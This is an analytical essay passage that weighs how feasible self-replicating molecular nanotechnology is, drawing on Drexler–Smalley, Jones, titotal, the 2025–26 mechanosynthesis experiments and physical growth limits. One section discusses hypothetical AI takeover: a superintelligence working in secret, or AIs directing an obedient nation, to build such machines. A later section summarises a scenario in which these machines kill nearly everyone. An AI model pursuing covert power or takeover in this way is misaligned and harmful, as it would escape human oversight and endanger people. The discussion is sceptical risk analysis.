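The general argument is convincing, since aeroplanes carry far more than birds and transistors switch far faster than neurons. But people haven't come close to matching evolution at self-copying, and no aeroplane can build another from air and sunlight. Weak forces may be part of the reason cells can copy themselves, because a machine that assembles things has to let go of them. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) compares building with strong bonds to laying bricks by gluing a hand to each one and then ripping the hand away.

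### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a cage-shaped form of carbon, attacked Drexler's idea in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that a chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms at once, so a machine would need many fingers to control them all. His "fat fingers" problem was that these fingers would be made of atoms too, so there wouldn't be room for them. His "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would bond to the finger carrying it and might not come off in the right place.

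Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. A machine only has to bring one reactive molecule to the right spot, because existing bonds hold the surrounding atoms in place. Enzymes and ribosomes control reactions without fingers. When the two men debated in print in 2003, Smalley replied that enzymes need water, and that a machine working in water couldn't make materials like steel or silicon. Drexler said that his machines would work in a vacuum and move molecules mechanically.

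Drexler had the stronger argument about fat fingers, since Smalley had assumed a kind of control that nobody needed. But the example of cells doesn't rebut the sticky fingers objection for a dry machine, because an enzyme usually releases its product into water with the help of random motion. Whether a tool in a vacuum releases what it holds depends on which bond breaks when it pulls away, and that has to be worked out separately for each reaction.

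### Thermal motion and surfaces

Richard Jones, a physicist and the author of *Soft Machines* (2004), had a broader objection. At the scale of molecules, random motion shakes everything and surfaces cling together. Cells use both, since the shaking brings parts into contact and the clinging helps them assemble. Jones thought that the same conditions would hinder rigid gears and shafts, and that engineers would do better to imitate biology.

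He also raised more specific problems. The surface atoms of a tiny diamond part might rearrange themselves, so the part would no longer match its design. Friction between moving parts might produce too much heat. The machine would need to bring in raw materials without letting in stray molecules that could react with its tools.

Drexler's calculation of σ partly answers the point about shaking, because a stiff enough arm in a vacuum hardly moves, but it does not address atoms that rearrange. Supporters took the criticism seriously, and the Nanofactory Collaboration has added Jones's concerns to its list of technical challenges, which it calls "lengthy but almost certainly incomplete".

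The US National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed the idea in 2006 at the request of Congress. It accepted that people could calculate what such systems might do, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict what range of reactions, error rates, speeds and efficiencies they would achieve in practice. Its main complaint was a lack of experimental results, and it recommended funding researchers who could connect the theory to experiments. Supporters and critics have both claimed that the review supports them, but the Council endorsed neither side.

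### Why simulating reactions is hard

A superintelligence would know the equations that govern chemistry, which have been known since the 1920s, but they are hard to solve because an exact description has to cover every possible arrangement of the electrons. If there are 100 places that an electron might or might not occupy, there are up to 2^100, or about 10^30, arrangements.

Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, uses the density of electrons at each point instead of following them individually. The computing required grows roughly as the cube of the number of atoms, so ten times as many atoms take about 1,000 times as much computing. But chemists have to approximate one unknown term in the theory, and the standard versions leave out the weak attraction between nearby molecules unless somebody adds a correction. Chemists often use a more accurate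 method as a benchmark, but its computing requirements grow as the seventh power, so ten times as many atoms take 10 million times as much computing.

A small error in the energy barrier E can greatly change the predicted rate of a reaction, because the rate depends on e^(−E/kT). Chemists generally regard an error of 0.043 electronvolts as very good, but at room temperature it changes the predicted rate by a factor of about 5. An error of 0.2 electronvolts, which is common with methods that use less computation, changes it by a factor of more than 2,000.

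A LessWrong commenter who runs a company trying to build Drexler's kind of nanotechnology said simulations of diamond reactions that used little computing power had given precise predictions that proved wrong in the laboratory. He thought no amount of intelligence could replace the missing experiments, and compared doing without them to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back. His opponent imagined 10,000 brilliant engineers thinking for a billion years with limited computing and no interesting experiments, and gave them perhaps a 40 per cent chance of success.

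The comparison with hidden fingers seems too pessimistic, because known physics constrains the answer. A careful designer could use only reactions where the right outcome is favoured so strongly that the approximations don't matter. But that would leave fewer reactions to build with, and it's unclear whether they would be enough for a whole machine.

### titotal on "diamondoid bacteria"

Yudkowsky has called the self-copying machines in his lower-bound scenario "diamondoid bacteria". titotal, who simulates nanoscale systems professionally, investigated the research behind the phrase and found that only Yudkowsky and people quoting him used it. The closest scientific work was the Nanofactory Collaboration's attempt to build diamond by mechanosynthesis. The group had hoped to build complex structures in parallel by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

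Nearly all of the group's published work was theoretical. In one paper, the researchers simulated a tool meant to leave two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Pulling the tool away was the hard part, because the atoms would reach a lower energy by coming away with it. One version of the tool failed in four simulations out of five, and another failed every time. In a later simulation by the group, the better tool succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe. The simulations also suggested that two tools would stick together permanently if they touched, which is a specific form of Smalley's sticky-fingers problem.

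The only experimental team to join the project was led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. He told titotal that his group had spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images. Diamond surfaces are hard to prepare, and diamond damages the microscope's tip, which the team then had to repair on a different material. Simulations of the perfect tool would not have revealed these problems. The group switched to silicon and did better.

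titotal called the field "fairly dead" and guessed that molecular manufacturing was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it was possible at all. Supporters had been badly wrong before. In 1999 Yudkowsky had guessed that it would arrive by 2010. Moriarty added in 2023 that nobody had yet used a microscope tip to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure from atoms.

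### Experiments up to 2026

Research on diamond mechanosynthesis continued after 2011, though it was less visible. According to Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a blog post by one of the researchers, papers stopped that year and patent applications replaced them. The Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies began publishing its experiments in August 2025, and Freitas and Merkle co-wrote its latest papers.

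A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip over a flat surface, and researchers seldom know exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged. In the company's inverted version, described in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025), a flat silicon probe moves over tall molecules standing on a surface. Each molecule acts as a tip with a known structure and can also exchange atoms with the probe. The first demonstration removed hydrogen atoms.

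In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) then used such molecules to place pairs of carbon atoms on silicon. They arranged nine pairs in an X, and extended some pairs into four-atom chains by adding a second pair. A companion paper by Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, reports work on bare silicon and the removal of silicon atoms.

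| Operation | Temperature | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a carbon pair on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 (54%) |
| Placing a carbon pair on a prepared site | 4 K | 184 of 197 (93%) |
| Placing a second pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 (97%) |
| Extending one of the pairs to four atoms | 4 K | 45 of 49 (92%) |
| Extending the other pair to four atoms | 4 K | 27 of 32 (84%) |
| Removing a silicon atom with a redesigned molecule | 4 K | 63 of 63 |
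| Removing a silicon atom with a redesigned molecule | 77 K | 100 of 100 |

These results are an advance on the situation Moriarty described, because the researchers formed chosen bonds and built on top of earlier ones. They also show that chemists can sometimes solve the "sticky fingers" problem. On bare silicon, the molecule often pulled an atom off the surface instead of leaving carbon behind, but preparing the site first mostly fixed this.

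The two papers give some support to each side of the argument about simulation, because calculation was a good guide to which bond would break when the difference between the bonds was large, but a poor one when it was small. In the original molecule, the two bonds competing to break differed by only 0.029 electronvolts in the calculations, and Blue and colleagues say that this small difference made the outcome hard to predict. They then changed one atom, which strengthened a key bond by about 0.28 electronvolts, and expected the new version to favour removing silicon. It did so every time.

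Jones's worry about surfaces also has some support. When the researchers removed silicon atoms from neighbouring sites, the remaining atoms sometimes rearranged into new structures, even at 4 K (−269 °C). The researchers could often explain the new arrangement afterwards, but the designer of a machine built this way would have to allow for every such change in advance.

Molecular manufacturing would need far more reliable operations. The chance of completing all four steps in the carbon sequence is 0.93 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.84, or about 70 per cent. A sequence of fifty steps, each with a 93 per cent success rate, would succeed less than 3 per cent of the time. Even 163 successes without a failure imply only that the failure rate is probably below about 2 per cent, and Drexler's target was one in 10^15. Correcting mistakes would help, and the researchers have removed some stray silicon atoms,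 but a machine that could copy itself would have to find and fix its errors on its own.

A 10^−15 kg machine made of carbon would need about 25 billion pairs of atoms, and a single microscope placing one pair a minute would take nearly 48,000 years to build it. All the results come from one company, which identified its products by comparing microscope images with simulations, and other laboratories would need to repeat the experiments. titotal's verdict that the field was nearly dead is out of date, but this work is still much closer to the start of the original plan than to a nanofactory.

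### What AI protein design can and can't do

Many supporters expect the first molecular factories to come from biology. Drexler suggested in 1981 that engineers could design proteins and use them to build better tools. Yudkowsky recalls in *AGI Ruin* that critics once questioned whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which was nowhere near a superintelligence, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments could measure them.

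DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had determined over half a century. Mechanosynthesis has no comparable dataset. The 2026 papers from CBN report a few hundred attempts at a handful of reactions. An AI might need less data than AlphaFold did, but somebody would still have to collect much of it in a laboratory.

AI can now predict the shapes of existing proteins and design new ones. David Baker's group at the University of Washington has produced many that attach to chosen molecules. In 2022 Alexis Courbet and colleagues in the group designed protein parts that fitted together like an axle and a rotor. The parts seemed able to take up different positions relative to each other, but they moved only at random, not in one direction as a motor would. In 2025 Anna Lauko and colleagues, also in Baker's group, designed enzymes that carried out a multi-step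 reaction. Researchers typically still have to make and test a number of designs to find one that works well.

Designing a whole self-copying system is much harder. Freitas and Merkle cited estimates from the 1990s that the simplest possible microbe would need about 256 to 300 genes. In 2016 the J. Craig Venter Institute made a living cell with 473 genes by removing as many genes as it could from an existing bacterium and testing whether the cell survived. Nobody knew what 149 of the remaining genes did, which suggests that people couldn't have designed even a cell this simple from theory alone.

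Protein tools would also have to work despite being far more flexible than diamond. titotal asks why a protein would hold a reactive molecule more steadily than a computer-controlled microscope does. Ribosomes avoid the problem by holding the right molecules close enough together to react. That works for the building blocks of proteins, but it doesn't show that a similar machine could assemble diamond.

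### Whether a superintelligence could do it quickly

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could develop advanced nanotechnology fairly soon, though they acknowledge that this is a guess. They believe the problem can be solved mostly by thinking, and they don't expect the testing to take long.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, told titotal that the slow pace of human research mattered less than whether a million superintelligences could succeed within a few years. The two mostly agreed about what is possible in principle, and both thought it at least about 95 per cent likely that physics permits some self-copying system more impressive than existing microbes. They disagreed about whether such a system could be made of diamond, which Kokotajlo thought 80 per cent likely and titotal no more than 10. They disagreed most about speed. Kokotajlo guessed that his million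 superintelligences had a 50 per cent chance of building something very powerful in time, but only about a 5 per cent chance that it would be made of diamond. He said he had more or less made the numbers up.

titotal thought an AI working in secret would face a dilemma. If it hired people to run its experiments, the work would go at a human pace. If it wanted to do without them, it would need an automated laboratory, and people would have to build that first. Kokotajlo answered that people could act as the AI's hands without slowing it down much, and that an automated laboratory might take only a year or two if the AIs had an obedient nation to help them. titotal replied that some citizens would warn the outside world, and that an AI able to prevent this through mind control would hardly need nanotechnology.

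titotal's last point seems right. AIs that already command a nation have most of what they need for a takeover by familiar means, so molecular manufacturing might make their victory permanent but would not be how they won it. The more worrying case is an AI that could work secretly in a small laboratory, and there the need for experiments is a serious obstacle. One reply to *diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, as titotal's post is titled on LessWrong, adds that an AI might need far more computing to invent nanotechnology, and might need nanotechnology to get that much computing.

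Past progress is a poor guide to how fast mechanosynthesis could advance, because few people have worked on it and the Nanofactory Collaboration had much less money than it wanted. A large and open programme with good AI might achieve in a few years what took these groups decades, but it would also be easy to notice.

### What would limit self-copying machines

Suppose somebody built a machine weighing 10^−15 kg that copied itself every hour. After n hours, the machines would weigh 2^n × 10^−15 kg. Since 2^50 is about 1.1 × 10^15, they would reach a kilogram after 50 hours. After another 50 hours, they would weigh over a trillion tonnes, more than twice the carbon in all living things. The doubling time matters much more than the starting weight. Starting with a thousand times as much would save only ten hours, but if each copy took a day, the first kilogram would take 50 days.

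The machines would also have to copy themselves faster than they broke. If each one has a chance p of making a working copy in an hour and a chance d of breaking down, the population multiplies by

1 + p − d

each hour. With p at 50 per cent and no breakdowns, reaching a kilogram would take 85 hours instead of 50. But if d is greater than p, the population shrinks. Early versions could easily fail in this way, particularly outdoors, where dust, water and oxygen might damage them.

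Raw materials set another limit. Air contains so little carbon dioxide that extracting a kilogram of carbon means processing about 4,800 cubic metres of air, nearly the volume of two Olympic swimming pools. Machines that needed scarcer elements might run out of them sooner. The sceptical post *grey goo is unlikely* points out that lack of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. A machine built only from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen would avoid that shortage, but its designers would have fewer materials to choose from.

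Extracting a kilogram of carbon from carbon dioxide takes at least 33 million joules, as much energy as burning it releases. To double in an hour, each kilogram of machines would therefore need about 9 kilowatts. Sunlight at the ground averages about 185 watts per square metre over day and night, so supplying that power would take 50 square metres of sunlight even with perfect efficiency.

Tiny machines have a very large surface for their weight. If each covered a square micrometre, a kilogram of them could cover 1,000 square metres, so light wouldn't limit the early doublings. But once there was about a gram of machines on every square metre, they would begin to shade each other. A colony that stayed within 1,000 square metres would reach this point at about its fiftieth doubling. New machines would then have to share the same light, so growth would change from doubling to a steady rate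 of at most 0.5 kg per square metre a day. At 10 per cent efficiency, the rate would be about 50 grams, roughly that of the fastest-growing crops.

Waste heat is also a limit. If the machines wasted only as much energy as they stored, every kilogram would give off about 9 kilowatts, as much as three electric kettles. Packed tightly together without cooling, they would warm by about 2 °C a second even if they absorbed heat as well as water does, so they would have to spread out or slow down.

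In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how such machines could kill nearly everyone, deliberately or by using up what people need to live. They cite a 2000 paper in which Freitas calculated that machines living on air and sunlight could in theory multiply enough to block out the sky and consume the biosphere in less than three days.

Yudkowsky and Soares also correct Freitas's paper, which assumed that most of each machine's weight would be radiation shielding because Drexler had assumed that a single hit would disable it. They say Drexler's assumption is false, so real machines could be lighter and might copy themselves faster. Drexler made the assumption to be cautious about what was possible, but in Freitas's paper it made the danger look smaller. Other figures in the paper make it look larger, so the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest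 that the true limit might be three hours or thirty days, and is almost certainly less than three years.

Three hours looks impossible for machines that rely on sunlight. Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, or just over a kilogram for each square metre of the Earth. With perfect efficiency, the machines could build 0.5 kg per square metre a day from carbon dioxide, so they would need more than two days to build that much. At 10 per cent efficiency, they would need about three weeks. Machines could go faster by using the energy stored in plants, but if they released even a tenth of it as heat within three hours, they would heat the planet faster than the Sun does. Freitas estimated that machines feeding on living matter would need about 20 months to finish if they were to add no more than about 4 °C to global warming. He thought that anything much faster would produce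 enough heat for people to detect it early, although a warning would help only if they already had a way to stop the machines.
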